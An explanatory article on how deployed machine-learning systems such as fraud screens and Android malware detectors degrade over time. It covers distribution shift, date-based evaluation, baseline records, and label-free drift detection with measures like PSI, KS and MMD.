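# Keeping deployed AI systems robust, private and fair as attackers and data change

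## What changes after an AI system is released

AI reliability is the study of whether an AI system keeps doing its job after people have come to depend on it. Most of these systems use a machine-learning model, a program that learns from past examples how to sort or score new ones. Before release, the developer usually tests the model on examples it has not seen, and may also check how well it withstands attack, whether it reveals personal data and whether it treats groups of people alike. The results cover one version of the model, one set of data and the attacks someone thought to try, and any of these can change after release. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written for the US Department of Defense, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) consider it likely that performance will change after deployment. They make any declaration that a system is fit for use depend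 on continuing work to keep it fit.

### What reliability means

A reliable item does what its users require, without failing, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Engineers settled on this meaning long before machine learning. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes the definition from an international standard. It is part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, which NIST is now revising. Engineers measure reliability as a probability, R(t), the chance that a system runs from release to time t without failing. If a system has a 1% chance of failing in any given week, and the weeks are independent, its chance of surviving one week is 99% and its chance of surviving a year is 0.99 to the power of 52, or about 59%. An accuracy score from a pre-release test does not account for time in use.

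*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) identifies three terms in the definition of reliability that must be specified for each system: failure, time and environment. Time can be measured in units other than calendar time. Miles suit a self-driving car better, and for an algorithm the natural unit may be the number of times other software calls it. The environment includes heat and vibration for hardware, but for the model it mostly concerns what the training data covered. An object that never appeared in that data is outside the conditions the developers prepared for.

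Failure is the hardest term to define. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, can reach the right result by an unsafe route. It is also impossible to list in advance all the web pages and requests an agent will encounter. They conclude that the classical formula does not yet carry over to agents, and they offer twelve working measures in the meantime. The classical definition fits much better when a model has one narrow task and somebody can eventually check its answers, as in screening payments for fraud.

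### A payment screen and its errors

A hypothetical bank uses a model to screen 100,000 payments a week, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. At release, the model catches 900 of the fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 990 of the 99,000 legitimate ones. The bank's customers fall into two groups, A and B, with the same fraud rate, and the model has the same error rates for both.

| Per week, at release | All | Group A | Group B |
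|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Fraudulent payments | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Frauds caught | 900 | 720 | 180 |
| Frauds missed | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Honest payments | 99,000 | 79,200 | 19,800 |
| Honest payments wrongly flagged | 990 | 792 | 198 |

The false-negative rate is the share of frauds that the model misses, here 10%. The recall is the share it catches, here 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of honest payments that it wrongly flags, here 1%. Because honest payments outnumber frauds by 99 to 1, even this low rate means that most of the week's 1,890 flags fall on honest customers. The precision, which is the share of flags that are correct, is only 47.6%. Overall accuracy is 98.9%, but it is nearly worthless as a guide because a model that flagged nothing would score 99%.

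Two summary scores are very common in this field. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either of them is low. It ranges from 0 to 1, and for the payment screen it is about 0.62. ROC-AUC measures how well a model ranks cases. A fraud model normally gives every payment a score, and the bank flags those above a cut-off. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fraudulent payment has a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every fraudulent payment scores higher than every honest one. ROC-AUC can't be calculated from the counts in the table, because they describe a single cut-off.

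### Robustness, privacy and fairness as reliability properties

Authors disagree on whether resistance to attack, privacy and fairness are part of reliability. NIST lists security, privacy and fairness alongside reliability, as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. *Update Opacity* (2026) likewise treats reliability as an engineering core within the broader idea of trustworthiness, and Rabanser and colleagues leave all three out of their measures. In contrast, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts privacy breaches and unauthorised actions as failures, along with wrong answers, and argues that the stated operating conditions should include attack.

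Much of this disagreement is about labels. Once a property has a measure and a limit, we can say whether it failed in a particular week and ask how likely it is to stay within the limit for a year. For robustness against attack, the bank can measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted frauds that get past the model under a stated budget, such as a fixed number of tries per account. For privacy, it can test membership inference, working out from the model's behaviour whether a given customer's record was in the training data, and set a ceiling on how often the best available attack is correct. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a system reveals, offers another kind of ceiling. For fairness, the bank can track the gap in false-positive rates between groups A and B, which is zero at release. The limits can't be derived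 from statistics, and NIST leaves both the choice of metric and the threshold to human judgment.

*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) describes several problems with applying reliability theory to the security of ordinary computer systems. In reliability theory, a fault corresponds to a subset of all possible inputs, and the system fails when normal use happens to include one of them. An attacker searches for those inputs deliberately, so ordinary testing is the wrong measure of how well a system resists attack. *AI Maintenance* (Chen and Das, 2023) explains that ordinary testing averages results over a set of samples, whereas adversarial testing is a search for the worst result among all the changes an adversary could plausibly make.

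Time is also a poor measure of security, because a system that nobody attacks can run forever without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues tentatively proposed measuring the attacker's effort in money, hours and skill, replacing mean time to failure with mean effort to breach. They conceded that the contrast between malice and chance may be subtle, since both look like unanticipated inputs to the system's owner. Still, their proposal explains why an attack success rate means very little without a stated limit on the attacker's effort.

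The analogy with reliability engineering also fits privacy less well because it assumes that failures can be repaired. Pan and colleagues count retraining a model or tightening its permissions as repairs. A bank can repair a model that has begun to miss frauds, but it cannot recall a customer's data once a stranger has them. Littlewood and colleagues note in a footnote that stolen information is unusual because the owner usually still has it, though its value has changed.

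Monitoring fairness first requires deciding what counts as a failure. NIST notes that ideas of fairness differ between cultures and applications. Analysis can expose a trade-off between two goals without settling it. Two reviewers might agree on every count in the bank's records and still disagree about whether the system had failed. The bank can still monitor the measure it has chosen, but a week within the limit doesn't prove that the system is fair.

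### Four sources of change

Hong and colleagues sort the factors behind AI reliability into operating environment, data and model. For a system that may be attacked, it is more useful to distinguish changes in the data, the attackers, the model or its software, and what people know about attacks, because a check that detects one kind of change can completely miss another.

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Here, x is the input and y is the correct answer, called the label. Three kinds of shift differ in what changes and what stays fixed, and chest X-rays can illustrate each one.

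In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each answer for a given input, P(y given x), stays the same. For example, a clinic may begin to see older patients, so its X-rays look different on average, but a given finding is due to pneumonia as often as before.

In label shift, how often each correct answer occurs changes, but the distribution of inputs for a given answer, P(x given y), stays the same. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a model trained on patients of whom 0.1% had pneumonia. For months it predicts pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients, and then in January it predicts it in 5%. The disease has become more common, but its appearance on an X-ray hasn't changed. Lipton, Wang and Smola suspect that the true share is even higher, because a model trained when the disease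 was rare will tend to underestimate it in doubtful cases.

In concept drift, the correct answer y for the same input x changes, so P(y | x) changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain hazy patches on the lungs, which doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

These terms are less distinct in practice. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift and global drift, according to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023). It also overlaps with concept drift if one reads the formulas loosely. During an epidemic, for example, a cough becomes a stronger sign of pneumonia, so P(y given x) changes even though the disease causes the same symptoms. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) add in *Drift Happens* that the three kinds rarely occur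 alone. According to Lipton and colleagues, one cannot tell which kind has occurred from new inputs without the correct answers, unless one assumes something about what has stayed the same.

The kind of shift affects how to interpret the error measures. Suppose fraud at the bank falls by half, to 500 payments a week, and the model's error rates hold steady. The model now catches 450 frauds and wrongly flags 995 honest payments. Precision drops from 47.6% to 31.1%, and F1 from 0.62 to 0.46. The staff who review the flags will find that more than two in three are false alarms, and may well report that the model has got worse. But if this is pure label shift, the model still ranks frauds above honest payments as well as it did at release, so its ROC-AUC is unchanged.

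Attackers are a source of change in their own right, because they respond to the defence. They drop methods that have stopped working and invent others, so that, as Littlewood and colleagues argue, security never has the fixed pattern of use on which reliability estimates rely. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, show what this looks like in nine weeks of records from a live payment service. Confirmed frauds ran at between 38 and 90 a week for seven weeks, jumped to 235 in the eighth and fell back to 103. One coordinated wave of low-value payments accounted for 206 of the 235. A conventional model that the researchers retrained periodically caught only 9.2 percentage points more of that wave than one they never retrained, since even its latest version predated the new pattern. (The weekly counts are sound, but the records include only a sample of the honest payments, so they give no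 usable rate of fraud.)

A burst of that size is at least visible afterwards, but fraudsters can also shape their payments to resemble honest ones. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that the distribution of inputs then stays the same, so a monitor that checks inputs detects nothing, even though the model no longer separates fraudulent from honest payments correctly. This is deliberate concept drift. The paper also describes poisoning, in which attackers corrupt the data that the model will later learn from. The bank would then have to look for the damage using labels that are themselves corrupted.

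Changes may also come from the bank itself. Developers retrain models, replace them with newer versions and alter the software around them. Even a small edit to a language model's standing instructions can change its behaviour, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that an update can alter reliability in ways that accuracy does not show. A system can also fail without any change to the model. Pan and colleagues describe a hypothetical maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current and a technician follows it, though no single component seems to have failed.

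For the payment screen, the most likely such accident is a broken data feed, for instance one that starts leaving the country field blank. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) sharply distinguishes this from true drift. A broken feed changes the inputs that reach the model but not the relation it should learn, so retraining on the corrupted data would be a mistake. A detector that monitors only the error rate may not be able to tell the two apart.

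The fourth source, knowledge of attacks, is the easiest to overlook because nothing in the system has to change. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of an attacker working through a finite list of possible passwords. Every guess so far has failed and the owner has recorded no breach, but the attacker has learned which passwords are wrong. She could sell that knowledge to another attacker, and its value approaches that of a breach as she nears the end of the list. She could also learn about the system without the owner noticing, by working off-line or practising on a different system.

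New knowledge about attacks increases the real danger, since an attack that once took rare skill may now need only a published method. It also corrects the owner's estimate of the danger, since the weakness was there from the start and the earlier test was not strong enough to find it. Suppose that before release the bank ran the best membership-inference attack then available and found it barely better than guessing. Two years later, somebody publishes a stronger attack that identifies many of the customers in the training data. The bank has not changed the model, and its payments look the same as before, so no detector on the live traffic will raise an alarm. The bank will learn of the problem only if somebody repeats the test with the new attack.

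## Setting a baseline that takes time into account

Nobody can tell whether a system has got worse without a baseline, a record of how well it worked at release. Developers often produce one by gathering past cases with known answers, training the model on a random portion and scoring it on the rest. This estimates how well the model handles more cases from the same period. The owner also needs to know how well it will handle next month's cases and next year's, which a random split can't measure because it puts cases from every period in both the training and test data.

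### Why a random split hides decline

Much of the evidence comes from detectors of malicious Android apps, because a public archive called AndroZoo holds millions of dated apps. A detector uses features of an app, such as the permissions it requests, to classify it as malware or benign. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and new families keep appearing. Suppose a family first appears in June. If a researcher splits the whole year's apps at random, the family will probably end up in both the training and test data, and the detector will recognise the test apps because they resemble the training ones. A detector deployed in May would have had no examples of the family to train on.

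Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in *TESSERACT*, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malware. They first used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data at random into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. Drebin, a well-known detector, reached an F1 of 0.91. When they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next two years, its F1 was 0.58. The F1 of another detector, MaMaDroid, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. The smaller training set may explain some of the difference, since the split by date left only one year to learn from, but a developer at the end of 2014 would have had no later data either.

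### Rules for splitting by date

Pendlebury and colleagues set three constraints on a fair test. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) restate them in an extended version of *TESSERACT* that uses twice as many apps.

Every training case i must be older than every test case j, so time(i) < time(j), where time is the date of a case.

Within each test period, the malicious and benign apps must come from the same stretch of time. Researchers have sometimes taken malware from an old collection and benign apps from a recent one. A model can then score well by distinguishing old apps from new ones, for example by detecting Android functions that did not exist when the malware was written.

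The share of malware in the test data must be close to its share in real use, which Kan and colleagues put at about 10% for Android in the years they studied. F1 depends heavily on the share in the test data. In one of Pendlebury and colleagues' tests, with the dates in the right order, the same version of Drebin scored 0.45 when 10% of the test apps were malware and 0.94 when 90% were. Developers can still legitimately vary the share in the training data to trade precision against recall.

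The bank with the payment screen could follow these rules by training on data from January to September and testing on each week from October to December, with fraud at its true rate of 1%. It should also check when each label arrived. If a customer reported a September fraud in November, using that label would leak future information into the training data, because a model built at the end of September could not have learned from it.

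Following all three rules doesn't guarantee a trustworthy score. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two Android datasets that both satisfy the rules and cover 2014 to 2018. All five detectors they tried scored consistently higher on one than on the other. They point to choices that the rules leave open, such as how many antivirus products must flag an app before it counts as malware. The lower-scoring dataset required only 4, while the higher-scoring one required 15, so its malware may have been more obvious.

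The choice of date also matters, because an app's creation date is easy to forge and old malware can reappear years after someone wrote it. Chow and colleagues sampled apps by creation date from the archive as it stood in 2019 and again in 2025. The two samples covered the same years but contained different mixes of malware families. They recommend using the date an app store published the app, because that is when a detector would have encountered it. For the bank, the equivalent is when a payment reaches the screen.

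### Area under time

A test split by date produces a series of scores, one for each week or month. To compare detectors, Pendlebury and colleagues reduce the series to a single number, the area under time (AUT). It is the average of the midpoints between successive scores. For N scores s₁ to s_N,

AUT = [(s₁ + s₂)/2 + (s₂ + s₃)/2 + … + (s_{N−1} + s_N)/2] / (N − 1).

Suppose a detector's F1 is 0.90, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 over four periods. The midpoints between consecutive scores are 0.75, 0.55 and 0.45, and their average gives an AUT of 0.583. The plain average of the four scores is 0.60. AUT is a little lower because the first and last scores count half as much as the others, and the first was much higher than the rest.

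AUT is fine for ranking detectors over a fixed period, but it's a poor way to tell when a detector is getting worse. A detector that went through the same scores in reverse, improving from 0.40 to 0.90, would also get 0.583, as would one that stayed at 0.583 throughout. Kan and colleagues report an AUT of 0.50 for Drebin over the 48 months from 2015 to 2018, compared with an F1 of 0.85 under cross-validation. When they recalculated AUT in three-month windows, it was 0.75 at the start, 0.31 early in the third year, 0.55 late in the fourth and 0.14 in the final three months. A baseline record should therefore keep the whole series of scores.

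### Scoring every model on every period

The score from a single split date also depends on luck. The months just after it may happen to be easy, or a new malware family may arrive a week later. The remedy is to repeat the evaluation with many split dates and arrange the scores in a matrix, as Holzinger and Colletti do. Each row is a model trained on all the data up to a certain date, and each column is a test period. The table below is such a matrix for the hypothetical bank. It gives the percentage of frauds each model catches when its cut-off is set to flag 1% of honest payments.

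| Trained up to the end of | Tested on Jan–Mar | Tested on Apr–Jun | Tested on Jul–Sep |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 90 | 82 | 72 |
| June | 89 | 88 | 76 |
| September | 88 | 87 | 80 |

The diagonal (90, 88, 80) gives each model's score on the latest period it trained on, using cases held out of training. The cells to the right of the diagonal give scores on later periods. Holzinger and Colletti average each set and call the difference the decay. Here the diagonal averages 86.0 and the later cells 76.7, so the decay is 9.3 points. The diagonal scores are slightly optimistic, because the held-out cases are a random sample from a period the model trained on. The cell just to the right of each diagonal cell is a better guide to how a newly retrained model will perform in use.

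The matrix also helps to separate the effect of an ageing model from that of a harder task. The March model's recall fell by 18 points, from 90% to 72%, but the September model also caught only 80% of the frauds in the last quarter. So roughly 10 of the 18 points are due to frauds that were harder to catch, and retraining would have recovered only the other 8. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) turns this comparison into a ratio, the old model's score divided by that of a model trained on the target period, which here is 72/80, or 0.90. The paper also defines a stability horizon, the longest gap at which the ratio stays above a chosen limit.

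Their ratio shows whether retraining would help, but it shouldn't replace the raw score. With a limit of 0.90, the March model would still pass after two quarters even though it misses 28% of frauds. The newer model is also an imperfect baseline, since a better method might have caught more than 80%.

### Twelve years of Android malware

The longest records of decline come from two related benchmarks. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) covers 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, for which the archive had too few usable entries. It trains detectors on 2013 alone and tests them on later years. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) uses about a million apps from the same years and trains on 2013 and 2014. The table gives average results for LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees. It uses static features, which a program can read from an app without running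 it. F1 and ROC-AUC are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test period | McNdroid F1 | McNdroid ROC-AUC | LAMDA F1 | LAMDA ROC-AUC | LAMDA malware missed | LAMDA benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91.6 | 98.4 | 97.5 | 99.6 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 40.3 | 82.3 | 59.5 | 74.1 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 35.7 | 84.0 | 47.2 | 78.0 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

Kamol and colleagues call their baseline test "IID", the usual term for data from the same distribution as the training data, but the test covers 2014, the year after training. LAMDA's baseline test covers December 2013 and December 2014. The 2013 apps are older than much of the training data, so that part of the test breaks TESSERACT's rule about dates.

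Other methods show the same pattern as LightGBM. Across the six methods that Kamol and colleagues tried on static features, average F1 was between 88 and 92 in 2014, between 39 and 44 in 2016–2017, and between 28 and 36 from 2018 onwards. Individual results varied widely around these averages. For LightGBM in 2016–2017, the standard deviation across repeated runs and both years is almost 32 points.

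F1 can fall because malware has become rarer, because the cut-off no longer suits the model's scores, or because the model has become worse at ranking malicious apps above benign ones. Each cause needs a different response, and the published figures partly distinguish them.

Class balance can't explain the early collapse. In McNdroid, malware made up 32% of the apps in 2014, 44% in 2016 and 29% in 2017, which is too small a change to halve F1. It matters much more at the end, when the share drops to 12% in 2023 and just over 1% in 2024 and 2025. As with the payment screen, F1 then drops even if the error rates hold steady: a detector that catches 90% of malware and flags 3% of benign apps scores 0.93 when 40% of apps are malware and 0.43 when 1.3% are. Some of the low average for 2018–2025 is therefore a product of how many malicious apps the researchers could find. (LAMDA has only 23 for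 2025, far too few for a meaningful yearly score.)

The cut-off probably explains part of the loss. In LAMDA, the share of malware missed rose from 1.7% to 50.5%, while the share of benign apps flagged fell slightly. Neither rate depends on how common malware is. These changes suggest that later apps of both kinds receive lower scores, which in effect makes a fixed cut-off stricter. Lowering it would catch more malware but also cause more false alarms.

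Even so, much of the damage in McNdroid is to the ranking itself, which no change of cut-off can repair. In 2014 the model ranked a random benign app above a random malicious one 1.6% of the time, and in 2016–2017 it did so 17.7% of the time, an elevenfold increase. This is equivalent to a fall in ROC-AUC from 98.4 to 82.3. F1 more than halves over the same period, but the two drops are not directly comparable, because a useless model gets 50 on ROC-AUC and can get close to 0 on F1.

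Haque and colleagues ran the same methods on an older dataset, API Graph. In the year after the baseline test, LightGBM's ROC-AUC fell only from 98.9 to 95.9, but the share of malware it missed rose from 22% to 48%. On this dataset, adjusting the cut-off might have recovered much of the loss.

An owner can make the division more exact by calculating F1 several times on the same later data. The first calculation gives the F1 that the system actually achieved. The second weights the cases so that fraud or malware has the same share as at release, which removes the effect of class balance. The third also uses the best cut-off for the later data, which removes the effect of the old cut-off. Any remaining gap comes from lost ranking ability or a harder task. The exact split depends somewhat on the order of the steps. The owner can do this only if they have kept the model's score for every case,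 not just its decisions.

### Slow, uneven and reversed decline

Performance declines unevenly, even within one dataset. Haque and colleagues found that F1 dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered in 2019–2022 and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. They suggest that data from the middle years had drifted less from the training data. On API Graph, LightGBM's F1 fell from 86 to 67 and then levelled off at 68.

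Whether a detector's performance declines at all can depend on the dataset. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) simulated detectors that learn from 50 to 400 newly labelled apps every month. On Hypercube, a dataset built with publication dates and a realistic share of malware, F1 declined for every method at every labelling budget. The decline was mild on a second dataset and absent on two others. Hypercube follows current guidance most closely, so its result deserves the most weight. It suggests that monthly updates do not always prevent decline.

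The broadest study outside security is Vela, Sharp and colleagues' *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022). They paired four standard methods with 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. For each pair, they simulated 20,000 releases, training on one year of data up to a random date and testing after a random delay. They then divided the model's error after the delay by its error at release. They found degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs.

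That figure may not generalise, because 15 of the 32 datasets are US airports and 11 are individual shares, so the pairs are far from independent. It also combines mild and severe declines. The individual patterns are more useful. Some models barely changed for several years. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for about a year and then deteriorated abruptly, while a simple linear model stayed accurate. In other cases the typical error stayed low but the spread widened, so an average would have been falsely reassuring.

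The expected error of a fixed model stays the same as long as the joint distribution of inputs and answers does. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift in the data. Their results do support two more practical claims, that a model can fail without any obvious change in the data and that two models can respond very differently to the same change.

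Holzinger and Colletti studied this difference between models using matrices like the one above. One task was to classify American school portraits from 1905 to 2013 as male or female. Convolutional networks, which look for small local patterns in an image, scored about 93% on the period they had trained through and about 79% on later ones, a loss of around 14 points. A small, simple network lost only 7.1 points, and large pretrained models whose last layer alone was trained on the portraits lost between 7.9 and 10.4.

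The paper advises against choosing a model on its initial accuracy alone. That is sensible, but a small decay doesn't justify choosing a model that was poor to begin with. The simple network started at 69% and ended at about 62%, and the convolutional networks were still much more accurate on average in later years. The groups also differed in model size, which may account for some of the result.

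On another of their tasks, sorting scientific papers by subject, most models lost only about 3 points. The pretrained model that supplied their inputs had already been trained on this vocabulary. The score was a form of ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on a classification cut-off, so the drop isn't directly comparable with the loss of accuracy on the portraits.

### What to record at release

The bank cannot use any of these rates of decline in place of its own measurements. For each property, it needs a record detailed enough for someone else to repeat the test years later.

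| Property | Baseline record |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Dates of the training and test data; share of fraud; cut-off; error rates with their counts; the model's score and the correct answer for every test case |
| Resistance to attack | Name and version of each attack; what the attacker knows; tries allowed per account; numbers of attempts and successes |
| Privacy | The differential-privacy limit, if there is one; whether it covers one payment or one customer; running total across releases; result of the strongest membership-inference test |
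| Fairness | Definition of each group; chosen measure and limit; error rates and counts for each group |

Every rate needs a margin of error. The bank's model caught 900 of 1,000 frauds in its release week, and the 95% confidence interval around that 90% runs from about 88% to 92%. For group B, with only 200 frauds, it runs from about 86% to 94%, so a fall to 87% the following week could easily be chance. These intervals cover only sampling error, so the bank should also record how much the rates vary over several weeks of testing.

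The same caution applies to failed attacks. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%. The ageing benchmarks above can't replace such attempts because they track ordinary changes in apps.

Privacy records need to be cumulative. The limit on privacy loss in differential privacy is usually a number, ε, and smaller values mean stronger protection. Each new model the bank trains on the same customers' data adds to the total loss. The bank should also keep a secure list of whose records it used in training. Without that list, nobody could properly test two years later whether a stronger membership-inference attack works against the model.

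Group measures need a new baseline whenever the bank retrains its model. In Vela and colleagues' model of hospital waiting times, a patient's age and gender could raise the prediction, lower it or have no effect, depending on when they trained the model. Equal false-positive rates for groups A and B in one version are therefore only weak evidence that the rates will be equal in the next.

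## Detecting a decline in accuracy when correct answers arrive late or never

A model's owner needs the correct answers, or labels, for recent cases to find out whether its error rates have risen since release. In most deployed systems, these labels arrive late, cost money to obtain or exist for only some cases. Some monitoring methods need no labels, and others need only a few. The label-free methods are fast and cheap, but each depends on an assumption about what has stayed the same, which the owner can't check without labels.

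### Why labels are missing

A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation, a customer's report or a chargeback, and a lender may wait months to learn that a borrower has defaulted (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*). *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay in a real card-fraud system. Its operators blocked 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day and a large majority within a week to ten days.

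Late labels also make recent results look too good. The hypothetical bank's payment screen catches 900 frauds a week and misses 100. If reports of the missed frauds came in at the pace above, the bank would know of about 30 of them after a day. It would then calculate a false-negative rate of 30/930, or 3.2%, when the true rate is 10%. To avoid this when comparing weeks, the bank should measure each week's rate the same number of days after the week ends, for instance ten.

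Other labels never arrive because nobody checks whether the prediction was correct. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) explains that a bank's investigators can check only a limited number of alerts. Payments that raise no alert stay unlabelled until a customer reports a problem, and some customers rarely read their statements. The bank therefore knows least about the payments it let through, which include the frauds it missed.

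Statisticians call labels selective when a decision determines which outcomes are observed. A lender, for example, sees whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model accepts only applicants who turn out well, so every label the lender collects is a success and the data contain no evidence about the people it turned away. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy calculated from observed outcomes alone may be overstated where it matters most, for example if the defendants whom a judge denied bail would not have reoffended.

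The remedy is to label some of the neglected cases at random. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a working system for checking the quality of online content, in which reviewers label most of the items that the model escalates and audit a sample of those it passes. Each audited item counts 1/q times in the estimate, where q is the probability that it would be audited, so it also represents similar items that nobody checked.

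Suppose the bank investigates all 1,890 flagged payments and audits a random 2% of the other 98,110. On average, the audit would find 2 of the 100 missed frauds. Each counts as 50 because the audit samples one payment in 50, so the estimated false-negative rate would be 100/(900 + 100), or 10%, which is correct. But the audit could easily find none or four, making the estimate 0% or 18%.

The bank could get a more precise estimate from the same number of audits, about 1,960, by checking half of the 2,000 unflagged payments with the highest fraud scores and 1% of the rest. If 90 of the 100 missed frauds are among those 2,000, the standard error of the estimated number of missed frauds falls from 70 to about 33. The estimate is still rough, but it covers payments that the investigators would otherwise have ignored.

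### Comparing new data with the baseline

Teams without recent labels often monitor the model's inputs and predictions instead. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of 136 works, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues describe changes in either as common proxies for performance. A drift detector compares recent data with a baseline sample and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold.

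In credit scoring, the most widely used measure is the population stability index (PSI), which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, compare with several alternatives. The analyst sorts the values of one input into bins. If bin j held a share q_j of the cases at baseline and now holds a share P_j, then

PSI = Σ (P_j − q_j) × ln(P_j / q_j).

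Suppose small, medium and large payments made up 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the total at release and now make up 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Small payments contribute −0.1 × ln(0.8), or 0.022, medium payments contribute nothing, and large payments contribute 0.1 × ln(1.5), or 0.041. These add up to a population stability index (PSI) of about 0.063. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change.

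The rule of thumb ignores the number of cases and bins. When nothing has changed, chance produces an average PSI of roughly (k − 1)/m, for k bins and m new cases. With ten bins and 100 cases, the average is 0.09, and about a third of such samples would exceed 0.1. With 100,000 cases, the average is 0.00009. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring and found that PSI raised frequent false alarms with fewer than about 200 cases. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that PSI also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one of the two samples.

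The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test uses cumulative shares. F(x) is the share of cases with a value of x or less, and the test statistic is the largest gap between the old and new versions of F:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|.

For the payment sizes, the cumulative shares of 0.5, 0.8 and 1 become 0.4, 0.7 and 1, so D is 0.1. The test calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least this large. It needs values with a natural order, so it doesn't suit categories such as the channel through which a customer applied.

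With a lot of data, the KS test detects changes that nobody cares about. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a customer base of 100,000 that goes from 50% male to 50.5% male. Chance would produce such a gap only 0.15% of the time, so the test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable. They propose a measure of effect size that doesn't depend on the number of cases:

Γ = Σ √q_j × |P_j − q_j| / √(1 − q_j).

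This gives 0.01 for the change in the customer base, far below their suggested limit of 0.1. For the payment sizes it gives 0.15, which is over the limit, although the PSI for the same change was in the "no substantial change" range. Limits like these are conventions, so a bank would do better to calculate its chosen measure for many past weeks in which the model worked well, and set the limit from those.

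PSI and KS are normally applied to one input at a time, so they can miss a change in how inputs combine. Suppose that at release half of the payments were small ones made by day and half were large ones made at night. Later the small payments come at night and the large ones by day. Half of all payments are still large and half still come at night, so both measures are zero for each input. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this change. It uses a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two cases are. With x and x′ drawn from the old data and y and y′ from the new,

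MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

If k is 1 for two payments of the same size and time of day and 0 otherwise, the first two averages are both 0.5. The third is 0 because no old payment matches a new one, so MMD² is 1. It would be close to 0 if the two samples came from the same distribution. MMD² has no natural scale, so analysts usually pool the two samples, shuffle them thousands of times and see how often a random split gives a larger value.

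None of these tests works equally well everywhere. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained image classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested open-source drift detectors on photographs from others. Detection generally improved as they enlarged the window from 16 images to 64, but the size of the improvement depended on the method, the model and the new collection. In one comparison, methods that check one image at a time wrongly flagged 83% to 88% of familiar images when set to catch 95% of those from the new collection.

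Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) prove in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that common detectors completely miss some patterns of drift, however much data they receive.

The model's outputs can be more informative than its inputs because they reflect only changes that affect its decisions. If the bank assumes pure label shift, it can estimate the new fraud rate from the share of payments flagged, s, as Lipton, Wang and Smola showed. The model flags 90% of frauds and 1% of honest payments, so the fraud rate is (s − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01). When fraud fell by half, the model flagged 1,445 of 100,000 payments, and the formula correctly gives 0.00445/0.89, or 0.5%.

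But suppose fraud had stayed at 1,000 payments a week, and fraudsters had changed their methods so that the model caught only 450. It would flag those 450 and 990 honest payments, for a total of 1,440. In practice, nobody could tell that from the 1,445 flags the model would raise if fraud had halved, even though the bank would now be missing 550 frauds a week instead of 100.

### How drift differs from harm

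*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (Darabi, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) compared drift alarms with a direct measurement of error in mobile networks. The researchers simulated a model that estimates how a radio channel has distorted a signal. Transmitters regularly send pilots, known signals that the receiver can use for this estimate. The researchers withheld some of the pilots from the model and checked how well it could reconstruct them, correcting for noise. This gave an error estimate for every window of data without needing the true state of the channel, which is unknown in real use.

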